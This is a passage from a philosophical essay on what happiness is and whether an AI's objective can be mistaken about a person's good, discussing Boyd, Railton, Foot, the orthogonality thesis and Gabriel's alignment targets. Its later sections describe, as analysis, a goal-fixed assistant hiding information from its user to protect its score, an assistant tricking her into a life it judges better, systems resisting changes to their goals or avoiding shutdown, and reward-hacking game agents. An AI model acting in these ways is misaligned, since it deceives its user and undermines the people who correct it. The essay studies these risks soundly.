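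Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, extends this idea to the moral use of the word "good". Roughly, he thinks a word refers to a property if people's dealings with that property tend, over time, to make what they say using the word a more accurate description of it. The property "regulates" the use of the word in this way when people can usually recognise the clear cases, pass on some true beliefs, and defer to those who know more. People can still make enormous mistakes. Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time, and biologists before Darwin were talking about species even though they thought God had designed each one.

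If "happiness" works this way, Helen's theory that happiness is pleasure is like the old theory that water is an element. She has been talking about happiness all along but has been wrong about what it is. She wants whatever regulates her community's use of the word, and she could have gone eighty years without finding out what that is.

Boyd also has a proposal about what regulates "good". Human beings need love and friendship, cooperation with others, control over their own lives, intellectual and artistic expression, and physical recreation, among other things. In moderation these goods support one another, and social arrangements such as mutual respect and access to education help hold them together. Boyd calls such a group a "homeostatic" cluster and thinks health is another example. We have to find out which goods belong to the cluster through research, because the definition of "good"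 doesn't settle it. He offers this as a plausible hypothesis about moral goodness, so applying it to happiness requires a further assumption.

That assumption could easily be false. If the pleasant feeling that English speakers often have in mind regulates "happiness", then Helen was right. A defender of the real-good account can answer, with Austin, that people also distinguish feeling happy from being happy. But we would have to look at how people use the word before we could say that Helen was mistaken.

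What a word refers to can also differ from what would satisfy the person who uses it. If a sailor from Earth had landed on Twin Earth in 1750 and asked for water, he would have got XYZ. According to Putnam, that isn't water, but it would have quenched his thirst. This difference matters less for final goals. The sailor wants water for what it does, so a substitute will do, whereas Helen wants happiness for its own sake.

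Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons raised the best-known objection to Boyd with another imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as we do, to judge actions, to think about well-being and to decide what to do. But they feel guilt more strongly and sympathy less strongly than we do, and a different property regulates their words. Suppose that our words track the consequences of actions and theirs track duties that hold whatever the consequences. On Boyd's view, "right" would then have different meanings on the two planets, so a visitor from there who said that breaking a promise to save lives is not right would not be contradicting anyone on Earth. Horgan and Timmons think the two sides plainly would be disagreeing. Freiman contrasts this with the case of water. Someone who learns that "water" refers to XYZ on Twin Earth will stop arguing about its formula,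 but someone who thinks we should save the lives will still think so after learning what regulates the visitor's words.

The same thing seems to happen with happiness. Suppose that on another planet, solitary learning regulates the word "happiness", and people urge their children to seek happiness in libraries. If Helen met them at forty, she would be much more likely to wonder whether they were right than to reply that she was after what people on Earth call happiness.

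Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, gets a similar result without any visitors. You wake up in hospital after a spaceship crash, and it seems to you wrong to push a man off a bridge to save several others. A nurse reports that investigators have traced your ship to a planet where total happiness regulates moral words, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement. You may still wonder whether it is right to push him, and where the ship came from doesn't seem to be the kind of fact that could settle the question.

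*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* discusses people who are moved between planets without knowing it. It concerns words like "ought", but Helen could be moved in the same way. Suppose someone takes her to the planet of libraries in her sleep when she is thirty, and her word "happiness" gradually comes to refer to solitary learning as well. At forty she says, "I was wrong about happiness, and now I'm going to look for it." The happiness she is going to look for might be different from the happiness she was wrong about, and she couldn't notice this by thinking about it. But it is hard to believe that she is talking about two different things.

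Some realists accept that people on the two planets would be talking about different things. In reply to a similar argument, Timothy Williamson asks how a lack of disagreement would show that the two groups aren't both stating truths that hold independently of anyone's mind, and *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses his question. This is a fair defence of realism and leaves Helen with a definite goal, but it doesn't explain why she should care which planet's word she learned.

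The two groups would be disagreeing after all if "happiness" referred to whatever fits the beliefs about it that everyone on both planets shares, such as that it is worth having for its own sake and that a happy life lacks nothing. But Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that the corresponding platitudes about morality are too thin to pick out any particular property, and the shared beliefs about happiness seem too thin as well. They are close to Aristotle's two conditions on *eudaimonia*, which Helen could accept while insisting that *eudaimonia* is pleasure.

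### What a better-informed Helen would want

Peter Railton's account of a person's good descends from the desire-fulfilment theory, but it starts from desires that Helen would have instead of the ones she has, and it doesn't depend on what her neighbours mean by a word. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and no failings in working out how to get what he wants. He calls the result A+, and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were going to be in A's position.

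The last step is there because what suits A+ may not suit A. The actual Helen might benefit from a careers adviser, even though a fully informed Helen would have no use for one. Heathwood takes another example from James Griffin, who says that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, even if a better-educated Griffin would love it. The better-educated Griffin might realise this and recommend toast for the actual Griffin instead.

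Richard Brandt proposed a related idea, "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) describes as exposing a person's desires to as much criticism from facts and logic as possible and seeing which survive. In an example of Brandt's that Velleman (1988) discusses in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles is supposed to ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after this process. Helen could have asked herself a similar question before she left medical school.

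On these theories, Helen's good depends on what she is like. Reading about the experience machine gave her a small piece of the information Railton means, and it was enough to change her plans. If more information would have changed them in the same way, then her good was never the life of pleasure she was leading. The stubborn Helen, however, might learn everything about hospitals, friendship and swimming pools and still choose the pools. Parfit considers John Rawls's example of a man who knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. If that preference survives full information, the theory implies that counting grass could be better for him. Many people find this absurd, but the theory at least never implies that a person's good is something she would not care about.

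The information should not include the fact that happiness is doing worthwhile things well. If we tell the informed Helen what happiness is and she then recommends it, her recommendation can't be what makes it happiness. Parfit makes a similar point about theories on which certain things are good for people whether they want them or not. A defender of such a theory could claim that everyone who knew the facts about what is good would want it, so his theory would always agree with the informed-preference theory about which things are good. But he would still think that people want these things because they are good, while his opponent would think that they are good because informed people want them. To settle what Helen's good is, we have to put Railton's question to someone who knows only the ordinary facts and has to make up her own mind.

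Helen might decide differently depending on the order in which she learned the facts. Suppose the informed Helen first imagines living through a night when she saves a child's life. The summers of swimming that she imagines next may seem rather empty. If she imagines the summers first, the same night may seem to be mainly about exhaustion and bad coffee. Both Helens end up with all the facts, but one recommends medicine and the other swimming. Rosati (1995) notes that accounts of this kind seem to offer a way of comparing very different lives, and that several lives may tie for best. Helen's case differs from a tie, in which one adviser finds two lives equally good, because here two advisers hold firm and opposite opinions, and Railton's instructions give us no way to choose between them.

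Either adviser might also be too unlike Helen to speak for her. Someone who vividly remembers every life Helen could lead has a mind no human has ever had. Heathwood points out that such an adviser might find the real Helen's ignorance pathetic and wish her ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Helen, but that would be circular, because what is good for Helen is what we are trying to explain. And if we say that the informed Helen's choice is already the actual Helen's goal, we commit what Berlin called a "monstrous impersonation".

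Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), applied this kind of idealisation to the whole human population. He proposed that a superintelligent machine's goal should be, roughly, whatever people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had developed further together. The machine should act on these wishes where they agree and be much more reluctant to act where they conflict. In his simplest case, a man asks for one of two boxes because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in the other box, so it seems right to give him that one, and he would thank us for it.

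Yudkowsky saw that most cases would be harder. He used "spread" for how unpredictable the extrapolation is and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the people as they are now. Helen's two advisers are an example of spread. Distance is small for the man with the boxes, who needs only one more fact, but at thirty Helen might have needed years of experience to see the point of going back to medicine. These terms make the difficulties easier to discuss, but someone still has to decide how much spread and distance are too much. Extending the idea to everyone is harder still, because people's informed wishes might agree on very little.

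### What kind of creature she is

Aristotle's function argument, in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7, derives the human good from the human function, not from anyone's wishes. He observes that for a flute-player or a sculptor, doing well consists in performing a characteristic activity, or "function" (*ergon*), well. He thinks it would be odd if carpenters and shoemakers had functions and human beings had none. Plants also grow and horses also perceive, so he concludes that the human function is activity that involves reason. The human good is therefore to do this well, in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

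Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot have developed a modern version. Thompson pointed out that sentences such as "The wolf hunts in packs" describe how a kind of living thing lives. They are not statistics, and can be true even if many members of the kind fail to live that way. Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), uses them to evaluate individuals. She thinks there is something wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join in the hunt. She thinks the same of a human being who can't be trusted to keep a promise, because human beings depend on trust as wolves depend on hunting together.

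Freiman thinks this approach can also deal with Moral Twin Earth. He follows Peter Geach, who compared "good" with "big". A big ant and a big elephant have no size in common, and we can't tell how large something must be to count as big until we know what kind of thing it is. Similarly, what makes a lens good is different from what makes a human being good. If "good" in moral contexts means "good as a human being", then the natural characteristics of human beings settle what it refers to, so it must refer to the same thing on two planets where people have the same nature.

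On this view, Helen could be wrong about her good even if all her neighbours and possible advisers agreed with her. The same is true of the stubborn Helen and of Ebenezer.

But it is unclear which facts about the species apply to Helen. Human beings have children, yet few people would conclude that Helen is living badly if she has none. Foot agrees that choosing not to have children need not be a defect, because the human good is not like the good of plants and animals. That is sensible, but it means we can't infer Helen's good from a description of how human beings live. We first have to decide which parts of the description matter, and Helen may suspect that people are choosing the parts they already approve of.

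The stubborn Helen may also not care. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a knave, borrowed from David Hume, who fully understands what justice is and agrees that his attitude is unjust, yet asks, "But what is that to me?" Helen could likewise admit that she is a poor example of a human being and still go for a swim.

A fact about someone's nature needn't be one of her aims, just as the purpose of the bridle-maker's craft needn't be his own. A defender of the nature view can reply that the Helen who changes course supplies the aim herself by wanting whatever happiness is, and her nature only has to determine what that is. This is a good reply if by happiness she really meant living well as a human being. But she could object that she wanted to be happy, not to be a good example of her kind.

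### Three lives for Helen

Suppose Helen could lead any of three lives. In the first she never works, swims every day and has long lunches with friends who amuse her. In the second she goes back to the hospital, nurses a difficult friend through a long illness and is often too tired to swim. In the third she moves to a remote cottage and studies mosses for thirty years, learning a great deal and seeing almost nobody. For each view, the table shows which life would count as what she was after under two different assumptions.

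| What settles her goal | Idleness | Friendship and work | Solitary study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, if Boyd's cluster of goods regulates "happiness" | Unsettled | Yes | Unsettled |
| Reference, if pleasant feeling regulates it | Yes | Only if pleasant enough | Only if pleasant enough |
| Idealisation, if the informed Helen cares most about other people | No | Yes | No |
| Idealisation, if she cares most about enjoyment | Yes | No | No |
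| Nature, if human beings live well by living together | No | Yes | No |
| Nature, if contemplation is the best human activity | No | Yes, but second best | Yes |

Friendship and work does best mainly because of the assumptions. If Helen's informed self would care most about enjoyment, or if English speakers mean a feeling by "happiness", then idleness does best instead. In principle we could find out which assumptions are true by studying how people talk or by learning more about Helen.

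Other gaps would remain even if we knew all of that. If the order in which Helen learns the facts determines whether she ends up caring most about other people or about enjoyment, then both idealisation rows are true of her and the view gives no answer. The two nature rows correspond to a tension in Aristotle. In Book X he ranks the life of contemplation highest and says a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with colleagues, while in Book I he calls human beings social by nature. Learning more biology wouldn't settle which of these matters more for Helen.

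Boyd expects cases like this, where something has part of a cluster but lacks the rest. He thinks that even someone who knew all the facts would have no reason to classify them one way or the other. He says the same about health. There may be no answer to whether a man with mild hay fever is healthy, but a man with tuberculosis is certainly ill. The student of mosses has knowledge and independence but no friends, so her life may be a borderline case, like the man with hay fever. Helen's life of pleasure may be one too, since it gives her friends, exercise and control over her own time.

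## Does the argument apply to a machine given an objective?

At thirty, Helen buys a very capable assistant, tells it to maximise her pleasure, and wears a headband that scores her enjoyment. The assistant plans her swims and lunches, and the scores go up. It can also read everything written about happiness. Suppose happiness isn't pleasure, and the assistant works this out ten years before Helen does. Would it change course, as she does at forty?

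That depends on its final goal, which Helen's instruction doesn't specify. In a *fixed-measure* design, the final goal is the highest possible total score on the headband. In a *best-guess* design, the final goal is Helen's good, and the system uses the score only because it is the best evidence of her good so far.

Imagine that both systems compare two plans for the coming year. Swimming would give Helen 10 units of pleasure and 2 of worthwhile activity, while going back to medicine would give her 4 and 9. (This assumes, generously, that one scale can measure both.) Let p be the probability, on the system's evidence, that her good is pleasure, and let 1 − p be the probability that it is worthwhile activity. The best-guess system values the plans at

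swimming: 10p + 2(1 − p)

medicine: 4p + 9(1 − p)

and recommends medicine once p falls below 7/13, or about 54%. The fixed-measure system compares 10 with 4 and recommends swimming whatever p is.

The fixed-measure system can still use what it has learned about happiness. If it predicts that Helen will give up swimming after reading the article about the experience machine, it has a reason to keep the article from her. It can make mistakes about means, as Paul did with his tonic, but it can't be wrong about what its goal consists in, as Leo was, because its goal is just the score. Only the best-guess system can make and correct that kind of mistake. Yet the two systems might give identical advice for years, just as the stubborn Helen lived the same life as the others until somebody raised the subject.

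An intermediate design makes pleasure itself the final goal, rather than the score. Such a system might discover that the headband fails to detect quiet pleasures and stop relying on it. But learning that pleasure isn't happiness would give it no reason to stop pursuing pleasure.

### What the orthogonality thesis allows

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine could therefore have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some weak constraints. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay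 intelligent for long.

The thesis permits both of Helen's assistants, since "the highest score" and "Helen's good" are both possible final goals. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* counts kind AIs as well as paperclip makers among the machines that could exist. The strong form of the thesis adds that an agent with a strange goal needn't be twisted or defective. If someone paid us enormous sums to make paperclips, we could work out how to make a great many, and a machine whose goal was paperclips could do the same reasoning without the payment.

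We can't infer from either form which assistant Helen is likely to get. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version on which highly intelligent agents *can exist* with nearly any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He doesn't try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly infer what is likely from this claim about what is possible, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

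This makes the thesis a separationist claim about possible agents. If a highly intelligent agent can have any final goal, it can have one that has nothing to do with its own good or anybody else's. It doesn't follow that human goals are like that. The thesis also leaves open whether such an agent would be rational in a richer sense. Bostrom mentions Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning, like the stranger with her stone towers.

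An intelligent system that protects its final goal can still accept some corrections. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to protect their final goals, because an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. By the same reasoning, the best-guess system would resist a change that made it stop pursuing Helen's good. But it would have a reason to accept evidence that the headband is a poor guide to her good, since relying on a poor guide makes the goal harder to achieve.

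Bostrom draws a similar distinction for human beings. We want our beliefs about our final goals to change as we learn more about ourselves, but we sometimes also change the goals themselves. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even if they don't yet. On the real-good account, Helen's return to medicine is a change in her beliefs about her goal, unlike the parent's change of goal.

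### Would a more intelligent system see its mistake?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that the orthogonality thesis can support the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument combines the thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon think this claim is about *general* intelligence, whereas the thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. If so, the argument is invalid. A system that surpassed us in virtually every domain would also surpass us in ethical reasoning, so it could ask whether its goal was worth having. If such reflection made it change its goal, even the fixed-measure assistant might behave like Helen.

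Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent system could think about ethics, but asks what standard it would use to compare goals. A system whose goal is to make paperclips still has that goal while it considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It will therefore compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its current goal will nearly always lead to more. Häggström allows for unusual exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the system unless it switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises it a huge number of paperclips if it does. The system would then switch, but only because switching would lead to more paperclips.

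The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a system couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if the system switched for that reason, its final goal had never been to make paperclips. The goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, and then pursue that".

The real-good account relies on the same inference from Helen's change of course, and Häggström's answer faces the same objection, that reasoning might have given the agent a new goal. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of the theory he is defending. He thinks the assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that knew them had to act on them.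 He doubts that all three conditions hold.

Parts of the argument are fairly popular. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Together these views seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

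Dung argues that they don't. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics and give good advice, yet be completely unmoved by any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that she is making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, but this would not make the machine any less dangerous.

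A discovery about happiness seems even less likely to motivate the fixed-measure assistant. "Helen isn't happy" is a judgement about how her life is going, not about what the assistant ought to do, so internalism doesn't apply to it directly. A swindler, for example, can know what would be good for his victim without being motivated to bring it about.

However, people do reflect on their final goals and change them, so why wouldn't a superintelligence? Dung suggests that people's true final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. He also suggests that intelligence and goals may be independent in AI systems but not in people. Helen's case offers another answer, which is that some people who seem to have changed their final goals have only corrected their beliefs about them. These people are poor precedents for the fixed-measure assistant, which has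 no such belief to correct.

### Goals that point to something

Intelligence could still lead to better values if the system started with the right kind of goal. A goal can be a pointer to something whose nature the system has to discover, as the machine in Petersen's example has to discover what the envelope contains. The orthogonality thesis, that an agent can have any final goal, doesn't imply that a rational agent can believe whatever it likes about what its goal refers to. Two systems that aim at human wellbeing but start with different theories of it should therefore come to agree as they learn more, without changing their final goals, provided there are facts about wellbeing to learn.

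This argument is sound and describes the best-guess assistant well, but not every improvement in a system's plans is evidence that its goal is a pointer. Suppose a government tells a system to promote its citizens' wellbeing, and the system plans to keep everyone mildly sedated. It then learns that sedated people die younger, and drops the plan. A system whose only goal was to maximise the total hours people spend feeling calm might have dropped the plan too, because people who die younger have fewer hours in which to feel calm. We would have evidence of a pointer if the system dropped the plan on learning that wellbeing isn't the same as calm.

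Writing "wellbeing" in the instruction also does not make the goal a pointer, because training might produce a system that pursues whatever the people who rated its answers approved of. Even two systems that did aim at whatever "wellbeing" refers to would agree only if the word referred to the same thing for both. If someone had trained one of them on the planet where "happiness" refers to solitary learning, further inquiry might make them disagree more.

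*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts a different kind of convergence. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that we should expect a system that reflects, improves itself and competes with others to keep such a thin goal. One reason is that, as the system's understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep translating between its new description of the world and the everyday concept of a paperclip. Competitors that pursued intelligence and power more directly wouldn't have to do this extra work. Over time, the essay argues, the winners would come to pursue intelligence itself.

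It is unclear how large that disadvantage would be, and one reader objected that ants are enormously successful because they fit their particular environments. In any case, the essay doesn't predict that intelligent systems will become kind to people. If the essay is right, the fixed-measure assistant might lose interest in pleasure and still get no closer to Helen's good. Like Joan when she gave up her health to win races, it would have acquired a new goal without learning anything about the old one.

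### A system without a final goal

The Gradient essay rejects both designs, arguing that rational AIs, like rational people, shouldn't have final goals. In its main example, a mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics, which tends to lead to more of it later, but she doesn't try to maximise the amount in the world by any available means. The essay sums this up as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who promotes kindness this way tries to spread it by being kind, and wouldn't bully people into it.

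This is an objection to the best-guess assistant even if its guess is correct. Suppose it concludes that Helen would live well as a doctor, and tricks her into going back to the hospital. It has identified the right life but treated it as a result to bring about by any means. If living well includes reasoning about how to live, as Aristotle and The Gradient both claim, the trick has already spoiled some of what the assistant was trying to give her.

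The essay in The Gradient proposes an alternative in terms of utility, a number that ranks an agent's options. A kind agent would add the kindness of the act itself to the kindness it expects of its own later acts, with a tighter limit on how much the later acts can count. It would accept a slightly less kind act now for a large gain in kindness later, but would not be cruel to get that gain. The essay acknowledges that devotion to a single practice might not be enough. An AI marriage therapist on Mars might treat its couple very well while taking the Earth apart to build more computers. The essay therefore adds virtues, such as kindness and honesty, that apply to everything an agent does.

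Even so, a question like Helen's arises for a mathematician, who can be wrong about what makes mathematics excellent. Is the mathematician trying to meet the real standard or her own idea of it? The Gradient answers that the standards of a practice are partly defined by how they develop through people's best efforts. If that is also true of happiness, some of what Helen was looking for may not have been settled before she started looking.

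### Could the machine have a good of its own?

The best-guess assistant pursues Helen's good, so Helen must have a good, but the assistant needn't have one. A machine more like Helen would pursue its own good and be wrong about what that good was. Could such a machine exist?

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, gives a reason to doubt that the argument applies to such a machine. Aristotle distinguished natural things, which have a source of change within themselves, from artefacts, which don't. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces because of what it is. A bed is for sleeping on only because people make it and use it for that, and it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie thinks advanced AI systems are complicated artefacts. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but a system's objectives come from the people who design, train and deploy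 it. These people may give it different objectives, so that what the training rewarded conflicts with what the company or the user wants.

Ends that come from outside can still lead to behaviour that nobody asked for. Fourie explains this with Aristotle's idea of "hypothetical necessity", which is what must be the case if some end is to be achieved. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams. Similarly, a system with a long-term objective may have to acquire resources when they are scarce, even though no designer told it to. Fourie focuses mainly on managing this behaviour and doesn't ask whether an AI system has a good, but his account suggests that it doesn't. If all of a system's ends come from other people, nothing about the system itself seems to determine a good that its objective could misdescribe, just as a bed that is too short is a bad bed but leaves only the sleeper worse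 off.

Something whose ends come from outside can still have a good of its own, though. Breeders gave sheepdogs the job of herding sheep, but a sheepdog still has its own good because it can be hungry, hurt or content whether or not there are any sheep. Fourie could reply that without its imposed ends, an AI system is just silicon and electricity, which can't be well or badly off. That is convincing about the materials, but it is less clear that training could never organise them into something that can fare well or badly.

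What a machine would need in order to have a good of its own depends on what a good is. If hedonism is correct, the machine would have to be capable of pleasure or pain. On Aristotle's view, it would need something like a nature, so that it could do well or badly as the kind of thing it is, regardless of its usefulness to anyone. The desire-fulfilment theory may be the easiest to satisfy, since it requires only that the machine have desires. But if the fixed-measure assistant wanted only high scores, high scores would be good for it on the simple version of that theory. It could be wrong about its good only if its good were what it would want after learning more, as Railton proposes, or something that didn't depend on its desires.

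Even a machine with a good of its own wouldn't necessarily be like Helen. Someone might build an assistant that could suffer but whose only final goal was a high score on Helen's headband. Its goal would then be separate from its good, as Hugo's cathedral was from his health. To share Helen's predicament, it would have to pursue a high score *because* it believed a high score was what was good for it.

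### Do trained language models have a stable final goal?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle whether language models have a stable final goal. Developers train these models to predict text and then usually adjust them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from a reward function. Dung suggests that in systems trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function determines the final goal, at least if having a goal just means showing a certain pattern of behaviour. He points to game-playing systems that collected points by circling indefinitely instead of playing the game as its designers intended. But he is unsure how far this extends to other kinds of training, or to abilities as broad as a superintelligence would have.

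We also can't infer a system's goal from its reward function alone. Fourie reviews work on "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. If that happened to Helen's assistant, its final goal might be neither the headband score nor her good.

Armstrong suggests, as an informal test, that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is probably one of its goals. The test is hard to apply to a language model that plans swimming trips for one user and hospital shifts for another. The model may have the single goal of doing what users ask, or it may have picked up many separate habits from its training.

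Researchers have paid more attention to instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, but Fourie describes the empirical evidence even for these as limited. Better evidence that systems avoid shutdown wouldn't identify their final goals, because avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. Observing what a system keeps and gives up as it learns would be more informative. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says its view would be weakened if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understood the world. It presents this as a prediction to check and reports no experiment.

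Helen's own test would be hard to interpret too. Suppose a language model spends months planning her pleasures, reads about the experience machine, and then writes, "I was wrong about what you wanted," and recommends that she go back to medicine. The model may have corrected its measure of her good, or it may have written what people in its training data tend to write after reading about the experience machine.

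## When a stated objective is wrong, what did its author want?

If a system tells Helen that it was wrong about what she wanted, it may have misread her instruction. Or it may have read the instruction correctly and concluded that Helen was wrong about happiness. To keep these apart, we need to distinguish four things:

- The *specified objective* is the words or the measure that the system receives, such as "maximise my pleasure" or the score on the headband.
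- The *intended outcome* is what the objective-setter, the person who gives the system its objective, means to bring about. Helen means to have a great deal of pleasure.
- The objective-setter's *conception of the good* explains why she wants that outcome. Helen believes that happiness is pleasure.
- Her *real good* is what happiness actually is, which we are supposing is doing worthwhile things well.

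King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, borrows the story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to warn about systems that follow instructions literally. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but he wanted to be rich and still able to eat. We can call this difference between the specified objective and the intended outcome a *wording gap*. The programmers of the boat-racing system that circled for points had the same problem, since they rewarded it for its score but wanted it to finish the race.

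Helen has no wording gap, or only a small one if her headband misses some quiet pleasures. Her mistake is a *conception gap*, a difference between what she believes her good is and what it really is. One person can have both. If Midas had remembered to exempt his food, he might still have discovered that being rich wasn't the good life he had taken it for. (A person can also intend an outcome that won't serve her own conception of the good, but that is a mistake about means, like Paul's tonic.)

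One way to tell the gaps apart is to describe the consequences to the person who set the objective before the system starts. Midas would object as soon as he heard that his food would turn to gold, without learning anything new about what makes life good. Helen would say that a plan for ten years of swims and lunches was just what she had in mind. We have to describe the plan to her by the events it contains. If we told her that it would leave her unhappy, she would object to that too, but we would have assumed the point she disputes.

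We can say that Midas intended his food to stay edible, even though the question never crossed his mind. Gabriel notes, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, that intentions belong to larger plans, which people usually leave incomplete and fill in later. Midas's plans already included eating dinner, which required edible food.

### What would a faithful assistant do?

Suppose an assistant is faithful if it tries to achieve the final goal of the person it works for. On all three accounts of final goals, a faithful assistant would refuse to starve Midas. The descriptivist looks at the description under which Midas pursued his goal, something like "being rich and living to enjoy it", not the sentence he blurted out. The separationist can agree that he didn't get what he wanted, whether or not wealth would have been good for him. On the real-good account, he also missed his real good, but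 we can understand his complaint without assuming that.

The accounts disagree about the conception gap. On the real-good account, it is a mistake about Helen's own final goal. If her goal is pleasure, as a descriptivist or a separationist may think, it is a mistake only about her good. (A descriptivist who goes by the last description in her chain of reasons largely sides with the real-good account about the Helen who changes course.)

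If Helen's goal is pleasure, a faithful assistant should book the swims and replace the headband if it proves inaccurate. The separationist would add that the assistant may owe her more than faithfulness. Similarly, a tailor who notices a suspicious mole on a customer's back should mention it, even though the customer only came for a suit.

If her goal is happiness, booking the swims stops being faithful to that goal once the assistant has good evidence that happiness is something else. The assistant still isn't entitled to force or trick her into going back to the hospital, but it should at least show her the article about the experience machine.

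If Helen's goal is pleasure, it is less clear whether the assistant should show her the article, since reading it might lead her to give up that goal. An assistant faithful only to the goal would have the same reason to hide the article as the fixed-measure system has. An assistant faithful to Helen would let her read it and then serve whatever goal she had afterwards. Most people would surely prefer the second assistant.

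### Gabriel's six options

Gabriel asks whether an agent should do what a person intends or what is good for that person, and considers six things that an AI system could align with. The table shows how these six relate to the four things above, if we still suppose that happiness is doing worthwhile things well.

| The system aligns with | Relation to the four things | What it would do for Helen at thirty |
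|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The specified objective | Maximise whatever her words or her headband literally pick out |
| Expressed intentions | The intended outcome | Give her the pleasure she meant |
| Revealed preferences | Behaviour, which is evidence of what she intends | Arrange more of what she already chooses |
| Informed preferences | Her conception of the good, after correction | Whatever she would want if she were rational and informed |
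| Interests | Her real good | Help her to do worthwhile things well |
| Values | Wider than all four, because other people count too | Whatever it morally ought to do for her and for others |

Gabriel's objection to instructions includes the case of Midas. A broad objective is so hard to state completely that a system will probably optimise a substitute, and even a substitute that is almost right could have a disastrous optimum. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives a reason for this difficulty, as part of an argument whose conclusion it doesn't endorse. Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" depend on abstractions that are hard to ground in physics, so any formal specification of them is likely to be imperfect. But even a perfect formula for pleasure wouldn't help Helen, because pleasure is the wrong thing for her to specify.

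Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on what he calls the "instruction-intention gap", although closing it may require a complete model of how people use language, including the culture and institutions that give their words implied meaning. But he doubts that following people's intentions is enough. A very fast system can't wait for people to form an intention about each of its choices, and their intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. If Helen is wrong about happiness, a system that understood her perfectly would help her pursue a life that isn't a happy one.

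Observing Helen's behaviour instead may not help. Gabriel points out that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Her swims and lunches, for example, fit a desire for pleasure just as well as a desire for whatever happiness is. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what people want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies. And people often prefer things that are bad for them or unfair to others. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may become reconciled to having less.

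A system could correct for such problems by aligning with informed preferences, but it would then be doing more than extracting preferences from the data. Gabriel also cites Hume's view that someone with full information and skill at choosing means could still pursue any end, including self-destruction. We could add that rational people must choose worthwhile ends, but Gabriel finds little agreement about which ends are worthwhile.

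Gabriel thinks people disagree less about interests. Most accept that well-being has some core elements, and the most widespread accounts include health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. A system that promoted these wouldn't help people to harm themselves. However, Helen already has most of these, since she is fit, sees her friends and runs her own life, so the agreement Gabriel describes may not extend to her case.

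He himself objects to interests because what benefits someone may not be what anyone ought to do. Stealing might be in a person's interest, and blaming an innocent man might be in a whole society's interest if it prevented a riot. We would also have to decide whether the interests of animals and future people count.

Gabriel therefore prefers values, by which he means principles about what a system morally ought to do. Such principles can leave people free to direct a system while limiting the harm it may do to others. The main difficulties are deciding which principles to use and who should choose them. Gabriel wants to solve these by finding a fair way to choose principles for people who will go on disagreeing, rather than by discovering the true moral theory.

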